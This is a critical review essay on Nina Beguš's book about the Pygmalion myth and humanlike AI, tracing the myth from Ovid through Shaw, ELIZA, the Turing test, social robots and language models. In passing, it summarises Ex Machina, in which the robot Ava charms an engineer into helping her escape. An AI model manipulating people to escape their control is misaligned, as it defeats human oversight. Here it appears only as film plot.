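# Nina Beguš's Artificial Humanities: A Fictional Perspective on Language in AI

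## The book, its argument and the Pygmalion myth

*Artificial Humanities: A Fictional Perspective on Language in AI* is a scholarly book by Nina Beguš, a researcher and lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley. It examines how stories about artificial people relate to the machines that now use human language. Its guiding story is the Pygmalion myth, best known from the Roman poet Ovid, in which a sculptor falls in love with his statue of a woman and the statue comes to life. Later writers named the statue Galatea, and Beguš uses the name for any artificial or remade woman in stories descended from the myth. "Artificial humanities" is her term for a framework in which literary study, history, philosophy and the arts inform AI while engineers are still building it.

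Beguš received her doctorate in comparative literature from Harvard in 2020. According to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Nina Begus*, she used fictional prompts to study how people respond to non-human entities as a visiting student at the University of Washington School of Medicine, and later joined a microbiome group at Berkeley Lab to work on the philosophical side of its research.

Beguš has given two accounts of how the project began. In *Making AI More Human*, an interview in Nautilus, she dates it to 2012 and the early days of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Siri seemed to her more than voice search because it was meant to feel like company, so she went back to the history of conversational machines. The account in *Humanities 2.0* (2025), in the Harvard alumni magazine Colloquy, starts in 2014, when she arrived at Harvard to study a Silk Road version of the Pygmalion myth and noticed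 the same plot in two new films about artificial women, *Her* and *Ex Machina*. She then talked to engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were trying to make machines mimic emotion, and they asked for her help. The accounts are compatible, and the second explains her confidence that engineers would welcome a literary scholar.

Beguš first presented the framework in her doctoral dissertation, also titled *Artificial Humanities* (2020), which covered more ground and included two chapters on assisted reproduction. The book concentrates on language. The University of Michigan Press published it in November 2025 after peer review, and the publisher's page for *Artificial Humanities* (2025) lists its length as 308 pages. The book is free to read, and the University of California's online record of *Artificial Humanities* lists a Creative Commons licence that permits non-commercial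 reuse with credit. Harvard Studies in Comparative Literature and a Berkeley library fund subsidised the publication, and Harvard's Department of Comparative Literature has announced Chinese and Slovenian translations.

### Two claims

Beguš (2025), in *Artificial Humanities*, makes a claim about the past and a recommendation for the future, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Beguš argues that fictional scripts helped push AI towards the humanlike model, the practice of designing machines to imitate people and judging them by how well they do it. She says AI took this direction "partly because of our cultural conceptualizations", but does not estimate how large that part was. She relies on the idea of the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a desirable or feared future that guides how a society develops technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and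 technology as social activities, introduced the idea in 2009 and applied it to small groups with the power to act, such as policymakers. Beguš wants it to include fiction as well. She thinks people lacked adequate words for learning machines, so they fell back on what they knew, which was themselves and the stories they already told about artificial humans.

Beguš's main line of cases begins with Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* (1912), whom a phonetician trains to speak like a duchess. It continues with the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its written conversation passes for a person's. The next case is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 and named after Shaw's heroine. Its users showed what became known as the Eliza effect, the tendency to attribute understanding or personhood to a program that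 converses. The most recent cases are large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

Beguš's practical claim is that people should conceive, build and use AI as a fundamentally nonhuman agent, and that humanities scholars should take part during its development. She does not expect users to stop seeing machines as persons, a habit she told Nautilus comes from deep human intuitions, but she objects to designs that encourage it. When Colloquy asked what machines might offer instead, she cited the unexpected moves of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

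The first claim leads to the second roughly as follows. If the humanlike model came partly from stories, it was never technically necessary, and engineers can choose differently. People who study stories are the best trained to spot an inherited story in a design. Because the story shapes early decisions, such as whether a product has a name, a voice and a gender, criticism after release comes too late.

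A design can come from a myth and still be good, so Beguš also argues that the humanlike model fails. She says the illusion of a person breaks sooner or later, and while it lasts it obscures what machines could do in their own way. Her argument depends mostly on this premise, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to want nonhuman design even if Ovid and Shaw never influenced any engineer. The case for having literary scholars work with engineers depends more on the history, since expertise in stories is less useful to a design team if stories had little influence on the design.

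Some of this comes from posthumanism, a movement in the humanities that since the 1980s has questioned whether humans should be the measure of everything else. Like writers such as N. Katherine Hayles, Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti, Beguš wants to look beyond the human perspective. She stays out of their theoretical disputes and describes her purpose as applying humanist thought to technical practice. She borrows selectively from posthumanism. Haraway rejected rigid boundaries between humans, machines and animals, but a rule that engineers should treat AI as fundamentally nonhuman needs some kind of boundary.

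### From Ovid to Rousseau

The earliest known version of the myth was a local legend from Cyprus, which the Greek writer Philostephanus recorded in the third century BCE in a book now lost. His Pygmalion falls in love with a statue of Aphrodite. In the *Metamorphoses* (8 CE), Ovid made Pygmalion the sculptor as well as the lover, and made the statue a substitute for real women. Unhappy with the women around him, Pygmalion carves a perfect one out of ivory, falls in love with her and prays to Venus, who turns her to flesh. The couple marry and have a daughter.

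According to Beguš, about a millennium passed before anyone reworked the story. In the medieval versions, Pygmalion often did not make the statue but saw it and fell in love at first sight. In one version from around 1100, a man who is about to marry puts a ring on a statue's finger, and the statue, believing it is his wife, chases the couple. Beguš suggests that the Christian ban on idolatry may explain the change, since Ovid's sculptor usurps God's role as creator. She uses the distinction again when she discusses modern technology, because a lover who built his beloved is more deluded than one who found her.

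Through all of this the statue had no name or voice. In Beguš's reading, she needed neither as long as her role was to be beautiful and compliant. Then, in 1741, André-François Boureau-Deslandes published a philosophical tale about how matter might come to think. His statue gradually acquires senses, movement, thought and speech, and asks what she is and what she was a moment ago. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's short play *Pygmalion*, written in 1762 and first staged in 1770, presents a similar awakening in a few words. Just before the play ends, Galathée points to herself and says "Me", then points to the marble and says that it is no longer her. Pygmalion kisses her, and she sighs that this is her again.

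Beguš uses philosophy to explain why the statue started talking about herself at this point. René Descartes had argued in the 1630s that all bodies, including human ones, are mechanisms, and that only reason sets people apart. John Locke, in his *Essay* on human understanding (1689), added consciousness, the perception of what passes in one's own mind, and made it the foundation of the self. If both are right, movement can't prove that a body has an inner life, since a mechanism can also move, and nobody can observe another's consciousness, so speech is the remaining evidence. To persuade an eighteenth-century audience of her inner life, the statue therefore had to say "I" as well as step off the pedestal. Her name has a similar explanation, since others need a way to address a being with a self of her own.

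This account of why speech came to matter so much is persuasive, though it probably gives Locke too much credit. Descartes had treated language as a mark of the human half a century earlier. In a passage Beguš quotes in her notes, he wrote that even the dullest people can put words together to declare their thoughts, and that no animal can. She also quotes Locke on a parrot that could talk and reason, which he would have called a very intelligent parrot but not a man. For Locke, then, speech could reveal a mind without making the speaker human, and this position fits Beguš's practical claim better than it fits her history.

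Her chronology is untidy as well. She calls Rousseau's Galatea the first to speak, having just quoted Deslandes's statue speaking 21 years before. She also thinks it no coincidence that the name and the voice arrived together in Rousseau, while a note traces the name to an obscure French version of 1746. On her own evidence the voice came first, then the name, and Rousseau's very popular play joined them and made the combination stick. (In English the name became standard only with W. S. Gilbert's comedy *Pygmalion and Galatea* in 1871.)

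Beguš's reading of Rousseau rests partly on a mistranslation. In her account, Pygmalion answers Galathée with "it's your soul", which she takes to link the soul to the object he has made. The French in her note is "c'est toi seul", which means "it is you alone". The link to Locke still holds because it depends on Galathée's "Me", but Pygmalion's reply does not support it.

### Machines that spoke

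Within a few decades of Deslandes's tale, inventors were trying to produce speech mechanically. Wolfgang von Kempelen, best known for a hoax chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside, also built a genuine speaking machine that imitated the human vocal tract. He worked on it for decades and, by Beguš's date, completed it in 1804. It spoke French, Italian and Latin in a flat voice, and its phrases included declarations of love and praise of the emperor. Erasmus Darwin, grandfather of Charles Darwin, had designed a talking device in the 1770s, with a wooden mouth, soft leather lips and a silk ribbon that vibrated in air from bellows. In 1837 Charles Wheatstone improved Kempelen's design.

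Joseph Faber went further with the Euphonia, which he exhibited in Europe and the United States in the mid-nineteenth century. He used sixteen keys, laid out like a piano's, to move the machine's jaw, lips and tongue. A bellows served as its lungs and an ivory reed as its larynx. It spoke German, spoke English and French with a German accent, and sang "God Save the Queen". Like its predecessors, it lacked natural intonation, and audiences were unenthusiastic.

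The Euphonia is also the early machine with the best documented connection to the myth. Faber sometimes gave it the head of a man in Turkish costume and sometimes a woman's. The idea for the woman's head may have come from a visitor in New York, who told him in 1845 that a female figure would be better because the bustle of her dress would hide the machinery. The same visitor described another inventor's female automaton as something in the Pygmalion line. At least one contemporary therefore connected these machines with the myth, though he was a spectator and his suggestion to Faber was a joke.

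Joseph Henry, an American scientist, was more impressed. He preferred the Euphonia to Wheatstone's machine because it could speak whole sentences using any words, and he proposed working its keys with electromagnets so that a message sent by telegraph would come out as speech at the other end. In Beguš's account, Henry introduced the Bell family to the Euphonia. Alexander Melville Bell, an elocution teacher, admired Faber's and Wheatstone's machines and challenged his sons to build one. His son Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. Beguš presents the telephone as the result of that challenge, which is rather hasty, because a telephone transmits a voice rather than producing one. Henry's telegraph scheme seems closer to the telephone than a talking machine does.

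Beguš links these inventors to Pygmalion because each was making up for a loss. Erasmus Darwin stuttered, and so did some of his children. Melville Bell's wife was hard of hearing, and Graham Bell's wife, who was deaf, wrote to her husband in 1895 that his work with deaf people was "hardly human" to him. The letter is striking evidence of how a maker can come to see a person as a problem in acoustics. But the general pattern is too loose to establish influence, since most inventions make up for the lack of something.

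Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the 1830s, fits Beguš's argument less easily. As a boy he saw a silver dancing automaton in the shape of a woman, which he later bought and displayed at home beside his calculating machines. Beguš sees this as an early basis for Pygmalion-like ideas about AI, but she grants that Babbage wanted his engines only to calculate.

The links she can document in this period tend to show machines influencing fiction. The French novelist Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam began *The Future Eve* soon after Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. In the novel, a fictional Edison builds an android to replace a friend's fiancée. The builders of speaking machines drew more on anatomy, phonetics and one another's work than on Ovid. To show fiction influencing machines, the book relies on twentieth-century examples, above all Shaw, who based his phonetician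 partly on Melville Bell.

### The plan of the book

Each of the five chapters pairs a technology with works of fiction and ends with a proposal for people who build such technology. The table is based on Beguš's overview.

| Part | Technology | Main fictional works | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Speaking machines, early computers | Ovid, Deslandes, Rousseau | Fiction helped steer AI towards imitating people |
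| 1. Inventing New Elizas | Chatbots, virtual assistants | Shaw's *Pygmalion* | Later assistants are no different in concept from Eliza Doolittle and ELIZA |
| 2. Illusions of Social Robotics | Robots and avatars made for company | *Her*, *Ex Machina*; Stanisław Lem; Slovenian and Serbian works; poems by women | The illusion of a human will break, so designers should explore how machines perceive |
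| 3. Pygmalionism and Paralysis in Medical Ethics | Devices that help paralysed people communicate | Stories by C. L. Moore, Alice Sheldon and Isaac Asimov, read beside two patients' memoirs | Fiction can inform medical ethics |
| 4. Language in Humans, Hybrids, and Machines | Neural networks | Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Richard Powers's *Galatea 2.2* | Existing concepts of language do not fit machines that use it |
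| 5. Machine Writing | Large language models | Roald Dahl, Andrej Tomažin, K Allado-McDowell; an essay by Daniel Kehlmann | Machine text has no subject behind it, and literary writing is a good guide to its uses |
| Conclusion | AI in general | *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* | The humanities belong in the making of technology |

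## From Shaw's Eliza to chatbots and social robots

### Shaw and the phoneticians

Shaw's working title for *Pygmalion* was *The Phonetic Play*. Its phonetician, Henry Higgins, takes on the Cockney-speaking Eliza for a bet. Beguš names Henry Sweet as the main model for Higgins, and Melville Bell and two others as lesser models. One of those two, Alexander John Ellis, declared in 1867 that dropping one's h's was "social suicide". Shaw shared the phoneticians' impatience with English spelling. He started writing Eliza's Cockney phonetically but gave up within a few lines, with an apology to the reader. He also left money in his will for a new alphabet.

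This debt is well documented, since Shaw discusses the phoneticians in his preface. Beguš also thinks Shaw took up the idea of putting language into machines, but she has less evidence for this. Higgins records Eliza on a phonograph, and near the end she tells him to turn the machine on when he misses her, because it has no feelings to hurt. But the phonograph was 35 years old by then, and nobody in the play tries to make a machine talk for itself.

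Higgins tests Eliza twice. At his mother's house she is allowed to talk only about the weather and people's health, and the guests take her blunders for the latest fashion. Months later, at a grand reception, she speaks English so perfectly that an interpreter Higgins once taught decides she can't be English and must be a Hungarian princess. Beguš calls both occasions Turing tests, though Shaw wrote the play nearly four decades before Turing proposed his test.

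### What Turing owed to Shaw

Turing's 1950 paper starts with a game for three people. A man and a woman answer written questions from another room, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which. Turing then replaces one of the players with a machine. Beguš says the machine replaces the woman, and connects this with a history of machines and women standing in for each other. Schwartz (2018), in *Competing Visions for AI*, correctly says that it replaces the man, whose task is to pass himself off as the woman. The game is still about gender, but the machine takes over the man's task of deceiving the interrogator.

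According to Beguš, computer science "translated" Higgins's experiment into Turing's test, but she concedes that there is no evidence Turing ever saw or read *Pygmalion*. His letters show that he enjoyed another Shaw play, *Back to Methuselah*, in which a scientist called Pygmalion makes an artificial man and woman. Beguš relies here on the literary scholar Lawrence Switzky, who thinks Shaw was "almost certainly a guiding spirit" behind Turing's 1950 paper and hears Shaw's wit in its prose. A debt to Eliza Doolittle is therefore possible, but "translated" is much too strong a word for it.

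Schwartz traces the imitation game to a Victorian parlour game, a closer source than Shaw's play, which would account for the hidden players, the written answers and the impersonation. Shaw's reception scene has only the impersonation, since the guests can see and hear Eliza and don't know that anyone is testing her.

The remaining idea is that conversation reveals a mind, and Descartes had already turned it into a test for machines in 1637. He argued that an automaton might utter words when something acted on it, but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said in its presence. He added a test of action, arguing that a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from knowledge. Beguš describes both tests and notes that in 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson pointed to their affinity with modern claims about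 machines. Descartes's language test is closer to Turing's than anything in Shaw, because it concerns machines and open-ended conversation, so Shaw explains little about Turing's test that Descartes does not.

The play fits better with Turing's proposal to build a childlike program and educate it, much as Higgins educates Eliza. But Turing could have got that idea from knowing that children learn, without drawing on the play.

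### How ELIZA kept a conversation going

The connection is certain in Weizenbaum's case. He wrote that he named his program after Eliza Doolittle because it "could be taught to 'speak' increasingly well".

The two Elizas sometimes sound alike. When Mrs Higgins asks whether it will rain, Eliza Doolittle delivers a forecast about "the shallow depression in the west of these islands", its likely direction and the state of the barometer. A young man called Freddy bursts out laughing. She asks him what is wrong with that and adds, "I bet I got it right." The question triggered a memorised passage that is accurate and on topic but fails as small talk. Freddy assumes she is joking, and the conversation continues.

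In an exchange from Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, a user tells ELIZA that men are all alike, and the program asks in what way. The user complains that they are always bugging people, and ELIZA asks for a specific example. The user answers, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," and ELIZA replies, "Your boyfriend made you come here." When the user mentions being depressed, ELIZA says it is sorry to hear that.

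ELIZA produced these replies by searching each sentence for keywords, each of which had its own rules. Words such as "alike" and "always" could trigger a stock question. In other cases the program split the sentence around the keyword, changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. It needed no information about boyfriends or depression. Its errors show the method most clearly. In 2018 Beguš told ELIZA, "I don't think you do," and it replied, "Don't you really think me do?" The program had changed "you" to "me" where English needs "I".

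Both Elizas therefore rely on stock replies to a cue, work within a narrow setting, and leave the listener to supply much of the meaning. Higgins keeps his pupil to two safe subjects. Weizenbaum's best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who can turn a patient's statement into a question without seeming ignorant.

Beguš also credits both Eliza Doolittle and the program with turning the other speaker's words into questions. The weather scene doesn't support this, because Eliza recites in it, while the program reuses what the user has just typed. Eliza also knows that she is performing and wonders whether she has done it correctly. The documented link is thus limited to a name and the idea of improvement through teaching. Nothing suggests that Shaw's dialogue shaped the keyword rules, and the program's conversational manner came from psychotherapy.

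Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to come across as a parody and show how shallow such conversation was. But some users took it for a person, and he was shocked that a short session with a simple program could induce what he called delusional thinking in normal people. By 1976 he was arguing that computers should stay out of therapy, nursing and the courts. A year later Weizenbaum, the engineer most clearly influenced by Shaw, used the Pygmalion myth as an image of scientific hubris. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, by contrast, hoped that programs could treat many patients at once.

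The Eliza effect is still strong. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company's language model LaMDA was a person, and Google fired him for breaching confidentiality. But the effect can occur without a humanlike design. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass showed in 1996 that people respond to computers and televisions as they do to real people and places. If the habit is that general, it probably comes more from ordinary social instincts than from the Pygmalion myth.

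### Assistants, drills and accents

Beguš describes virtual assistants as Eliza's grandchildren. The comparison fits, because in the last act Higgins cannot find his appointments without Eliza, and he tells her to order a ham and a Stilton cheese and to buy him some gloves. Shaw insisted that she was free to leave, but later productions hinted that she would come back, and the 1938 film ends with Higgins asking her where his slippers are. Beguš thinks this obedient Eliza shaped the digital servants that followed.

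Beguš doesn't name any designer of Siri or its rivals who had Shaw's *Pygmalion* in mind, but she can show that technology companies write fictional characters for their assistants. Google gave the actress who voiced its Assistant a biography of the character, who comes from Colorado, has a physics professor and a research librarian for parents, and enjoys kayaking.

Beguš exempts only the way Eliza learns from her criticism of the play. She compares Higgins's drills with a generative adversarial network, a design that Ian Goodfellow proposed in 2014. One of its two neural networks, the generator (her Eliza), turns random noise into an output such as a snatch of speech. The other, the discriminator (her Higgins), receives both real recordings and the generator's attempts and learns to tell them apart. The generator adjusts based on the discriminator's feedback until its attempts pass as real.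 In work by the linguist Gašper Beguš, a network trained on words including "suit" and "dark" produced "start", although its training data contained neither that word nor any "st" sequence.

Beguš acknowledges the comparison's largest limit, which is that the generator never receives the real recordings, whereas Eliza listens to Higgins constantly. She calls the speech profoundly nonhuman because of how the network generates it, however human it sounds. Distinguishing the process from its result is fair, but it makes the exception awkward, because the discriminator's feedback pushes the generator only towards resembling human speech. She says herself that this works much like a Turing test. If imitation is the wrong goal for a product, she needs to explain why it is acceptable for training. Researchers have also made the process more human by adding a simulated mouth with human limitations,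 and the output became more humanlike too.

Beguš also connects elocution to software that alters accents. In 2021 three former Stanford students launched Sanas, which reduces a speaker's foreign accent in English in real time. They said they wanted to spare call-centre workers discrimination by customers. Critics asked whether the software fought this bias or perpetuated it.

Beguš thinks speech lessons and accent software such as Sanas both address the listener's prejudice more than the speaker's clarity. Lessons change the speaker more. Eliza finds that she can no longer talk as she used to, while a worker who switches Sanas off still has the old accent. But an employer can make either compulsory, and some call centres already ask staff to take English names. Beguš concludes that the circumstances matter more than the technique. This is her most useful comparison with the play, because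 it clarifies a choice about technology and does not depend on Shaw having influenced anybody.

### Sophia, *Her* and *Ex Machina*

The second chapter turns from voices to robots with bodies, including Sophia, which the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics created in 2015. The company modelled Sophia on Audrey Hepburn and on the wife of its founder, David Hanson. Beguš takes the choice of Hepburn as an allusion to her role as Eliza Doolittle in the 1964 film *My Fair Lady*. This may be right, but Hepburn was also famous for much else. The company's website once described Sophia as "a real, live electronic girl". Sophia's makers supply most of what it says, and it unofficially received Saudi citizenship in 2017.

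In 1951, Turing wrote that he hoped engineers would not spend their efforts on features such as the shape of the human body, and he compared the likely result to artificial flowers. Beguš mentions in passing Paro, a robot that looks like a seal and has improved life in nursing homes. Paro supports her case better than Sophia does.

Beguš's best evidence that a story influenced products concerns Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a divorced man, Theodore, falls in love with an operating system called Samantha. The most direct evidence is a remark by Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika: "We wanted to build *Her*." In May 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted the word "her". A week later Scarlett Johansson, the voice of Samantha, said she had refused to license her voice to the company and complained that one of its assistant's voices was "eerily similar". Altman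 denied any intended resemblance, and OpenAI paused the voice. *Her* appeared after Siri, so it could have reinforced the fashion for humanlike assistants but not started it.

Beguš reads most of the film *Her* as a romance between two humans, conducted in speech. Samantha's difference from humans matters only at the end, when she tells Theodore that being with him is like reading a book she loves whose words have drifted almost infinitely far apart, and that she now lives in the gaps between them.

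Alex Garland tried to show such a difference visually in *Ex Machina* (2014), whose robot, Ava, charms an engineer into helping her escape. He filmed a shot through her eyes, in which facial-recognition markers flicker over a man's face and his speech sounds like pulses of noise, but left it out of the film. Beguš concludes that nonhuman perception is very hard to put on screen. Garland's explanation only partly supports this conclusion. He said that the shot did not look right, but also that it might make viewers see Ava as a "cold robot", which was not how he saw her.

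Here Beguš advises engineers to build a new kind of relational machine first and describe it along the way, because describing it in advance would limit it. This is hard to reconcile with her introduction, where she asks for a philosophy that comes before AI's creation.

### The statue's side

Beguš turns to Slavic fiction partly to show how the myth changes with its surroundings. In Dušan Makavejev's short film *Don't Believe in Monuments* (1958), a young woman tries to make love to a statue of a man in a park. The scene mocked socialist Yugoslavia's official monuments, and the authorities kept the film off screens until 1964. Rudi Šeligo's Slovenian novel *The Triptych of Agata Schwarzkobler* (1968) describes an office worker through the objects she uses and the men who handle her. These works show that the same plot can have quite different political meanings, though they reveal little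 about how anyone built a robot.

Women poets made the statue the speaker. In an 1850 poem by Frances Sargent Locke Osgood, she trembles at her maker's kisses and declares herself alive because she loves. But Elizabeth Stuart Phelps Ward's Galatea (1884) asks for a moment to consider whether she wants to live, and Genevieve Taggard's (1929) begs to be marble again.

Beguš argues that men explored the statue's inner life only after women had done so, but Deslandes's statue of 1741, who asks what she is, counts against this. Zoran Nešković's Serbian story, from a 1989 anthology, is a late example of a man exploring that inner life. A cosmonaut wants his android companion to love him freely, so he removes her programming, and she tells him that he disgusts her.

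These statues protest as women whom men have treated as things, which makes Galatea more human. Beguš has to turn to the Polish writer Stanisław Lem to find a mind that really is different. In "The Mask" (1974), a robot built as an irresistible woman strips off her skin and becomes a scorpion-like hunter, but she ends up confessing to a monk, and Beguš still finds her profoundly human. Lem imagined a less human mind in Golem XIV, a military supercomputer that outgrows its purpose and loses interest in people.

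### Other reasons to imitate people

Lem took the name from the golem of Jewish legend, a clay man whom ritual words bring to life. Beguš notes that the golem tradition influenced Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for a labourer. The golem is a more natural ancestor for a machine that carries out orders than a statue made for love is. But the golem cannot speak, so it does little to explain chatbots.

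*Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the journal *AI & Society*, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on Isaac Asimov's robot story "Runaround" (1942). Minsky said that after the story appeared, he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". His remark supports the general claim that fiction affected AI research, but it concerns Asimov's story rather than *Pygmalion*.

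Computing also had a rival tradition that aimed at partnership with people rather than imitation of them. Schwartz contrasts Turing with J. C. R. Licklider, whose 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" proposed that people set goals and judge results while computers do the routine work. Licklider objected that imitation would limit computers to what people already did, and that people and computers had different strengths. Beguš's practical claim is similar. Licklider's example helps her show that the humanlike model was a choice, but it also shows that an engineer could reject the model without studying the myths behind it.

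Commercial motives also explain a good deal. People already know how to talk, so they need little instruction to use a conversational assistant, and Apple told customers to talk to Siri as they would to a person. Replika advertises a companion that is "Always on your side", which has obvious appeal to lonely people. Profit alone does not explain why companies have presented so many of these products as agreeable young women. The myth may help explain that, as may the long history of employing women as secretaries and servants.

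Large language models raise a further difficulty for the historical claim. They learn from text that people wrote, so they would sound somewhat human even if their makers had never wanted a Galatea. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested whether such models can also pass for a person. They ran two randomised, pre-registered experiments with separate groups of participants. Each participant held two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the person.

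| System | Instructed to adopt a humanlike persona | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

If judges could not tell a system from a person, they would pick it as the human about 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real human beside it, while LLaMa's score did not differ significantly from the humans'. As Schwartz reads Turing's paper, a machine passes if interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Judges were right 27% of the time with GPT-4.5 and 79% with GPT-4o. Beguš, whose book came out eight months after Jones and Bergen's paper, still writes that machines have passed the test a couple of times or never, depending on the interpretation. That was reasonable for the earlier cases she discusses, but Jones and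 Bergen have settled the question for the standard five-minute version.

GPT-4o had also learned from vast amounts of human writing, and it did no better than a program from 1966. The persona probably made much of the difference, although these four scores can't isolate its effect because the systems with and without it were different models. If so, passing as human depends partly on someone inventing a character for the machine to play. The makers of Eugene Goostman did the same in 2014, when they presented their chatbot as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive its ignorance, and a third of the judges took it for human. Fiction serves here as a practical technique for imitating people, whether or not those who use it know Pygmalion.

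## Paralysed patients, fictional minds and machine writing

Beguš's third chapter is about people whose minds are intact but who can no longer speak, the reverse of a chatbot that can pass for a person without anyone agreeing that it has a mind. Her fourth and fifth chapters cover fictional beings that speak well, and then language models. All three chapters concern how much fluent language reveals about whatever produces it.

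### Locked-in patients

Locked-in syndrome, usually the result of a stroke, paralyses the whole body except the eyes and leaves the mind intact. The neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner named it in 1966. They seem to have known of earlier accounts only in two French novels, Alexandre Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo* and Émile Zola's *Thérèse Raquin*, and they compared a patient with Dumas's paralysed old man, "a corpse with living eyes". This is one of Beguš's better examples of fiction being useful to medicine, because Dumas described the condition more than a century before doctors named it.

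Two Frenchmen with locked-in syndrome, Jean-Dominique Bauby and Philippe Vigand, published memoirs in the 1990s. Bauby, a former editor of *Elle*, dictated his by winking. He felt "exiled, paralyzed, mute, half deaf, deprived of all pleasures", and when he wanted to hug his children he could only cry. Vigand wrote with a device that tracked his eyes. His assistant, Édouard, acted as his go-between and, after years of practice, could often tell what Vigand was going to say. People who would not learn to communicate with Vigand still treated him as an infant or an object.

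Beguš thinks Bauby would probably have felt less exiled with better aids. But his impairment was also more severe than the other memoirist's, as she points out, so the two memoirs can't show how much the equipment mattered. They are stronger evidence that other people took the loss of speech for the loss of a person. Studies she cites report the same pattern. They also report that many patients want to live and can live well with adequate help.

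### Speaking through a machine

Beguš compares the memoirs with two American stories about women whose brains operate artificial bodies. In C. L. Moore's "No Woman Born" (1944), a fire destroys the body of Deirdre, a famous singer and dancer, and a team houses her brain in a metal one. Her voice and charm survive. Maltzer, who leads the team, thinks she is frail and cut off from humanity. She replies that he has only been her doctor and that she can dismiss him whenever she likes.

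P. Burke, in Alice Sheldon's "The Girl Who Was Plugged In" (1973), has much less control. Ill, suicidal and despised for her looks, she agrees to lie in a cabinet and operate a beautiful remote body, Delphi. The team running the experiment feeds her advertising scripts, which are illegal in the story's world, and she doesn't realise how much other people are steering her. Delphi's lover, Paul, kills P. Burke by disconnecting her, thinking he is freeing a slave. The team then connects Delphi to another woman's brain.

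Both women speak fluently through a machine, but P. Burke's words are only partly her own. Beguš raises the same worry about communication implants. In one trial she cites, researchers used deep-learning models and a language model to decode words and sentences from a paralysed person's brain activity during attempts to speak. The language model helps by favouring likely sequences of words, but it could also replace an unusual sentence with a likelier one that the patient never meant, much as Édouard might have finished a sentence wrongly. Beguš doesn't draw this comparison, but it makes her concern more precise.

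Beguš's own evidence comes mostly from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant an electrode to relieve a disease such as Parkinson's. Some patients say they feel "like a robot" or "like an electronic doll", and some cannot tell whether a feeling is theirs or the device's. The neuroethicist Sara Goering and her colleagues want doctors to consult relatives and friends, who may notice personality changes that the patient misses. They also suggest adapting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that the device obeys only the patient. Beguš concludes that designers should deal with consent, privacy and control from the start, and that such safeguards would have protected P. Burke from both the scripts and Paul.

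Paul makes that conclusion harder to accept, because he is the person closest to Delphi and he fatally misunderstands her. Consulting loved ones is one of the proposed safeguards, and Sheldon's plot shows how it could go wrong. The medical argument rests mainly on the patients' own reports. Sheldon adds a clear case of a speaker who has consented and sounds happy but is still delivering someone else's message.

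### Dolls and companions

People who love dolls and chatbots imagine much of their partner's personality themselves. Earlier medical and legal writers treated "Pygmalionism", sexual attraction to statues or dolls, as a perversion or a nuisance crime, but Beguš is more sympathetic. She compares Masayuki Ozaki, a Japanese man who takes his silicone doll surfing and says he would never cheat on her, with the hero of the film *Lars and the Real Girl* (2007), who introduces a sex doll as his girlfriend. Lars's doctor and his whole town play along until he can give the doll a funeral and turn to a living woman. The press presented Ozaki as bizarre, whereas the film presents the same behaviour as part of a recovery. Beguš thinks much depends on whether other people affirm the attachment.

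Beguš also uses the scholar Hannah Zeavin's term "auto-intimacy" for addressing oneself through something nonhuman, which she thinks can help with grief. Eren, a Turkish woman, preferred her boyfriend on the companion app Replika to a man because "a robot has no bad updates" and she was in control. But her control depended on the company. In February 2023 it removed erotic role-play, and some users felt they had lost a partner. It restored the feature for existing users a month later.

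Beguš cites studies suggesting that Replika has improved users' mental health and helped to prevent suicide. She then says that experts have not examined such uses, which those studies contradict. Her complaint that technologists make the design decisions alone is easier to defend. She also argues that people should think of machines as nonhuman, but allows that some conversational products, especially medical ones, will have to accommodate users' habit of seeing a person. This is a large exception, because humanlike machines appeal most to people who are ill or lonely.

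### How language came to need a speaker

In the fourth chapter, Beguš uses a history of the concept of language to argue that the link between language and a thinking human subject is fairly recent and could change. For Aristotle, *logos*, which meant both speech and reason, gave a few men access to the order of the world. In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham separated words from any reality behind them, and language became something people made. Descartes took language as the sign of reason in everyone, and Locke treated words as a record of ideas acquired through the senses.

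Twentieth-century existentialists went further and treated people as the source of all meaning. Structuralists, following the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, described language as a system of signs defined by their relations to one another. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that every human is born with a universal grammar. Beguš argues that machines that produce language without a human mind have now unsettled all these views.

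The history weakens the claim that language is human by definition, but it can't show that a machine uses language in the full sense, because a concept may change many times and still end up right. Some of the history is also wrong. Beguš writes that no philosopher of language discussed meaning before Søren Kierkegaard, whose accounts she dates to the 1870s. Kierkegaard died in 1855, and Locke had already devoted a book of his *Essay* to words and what they signify.

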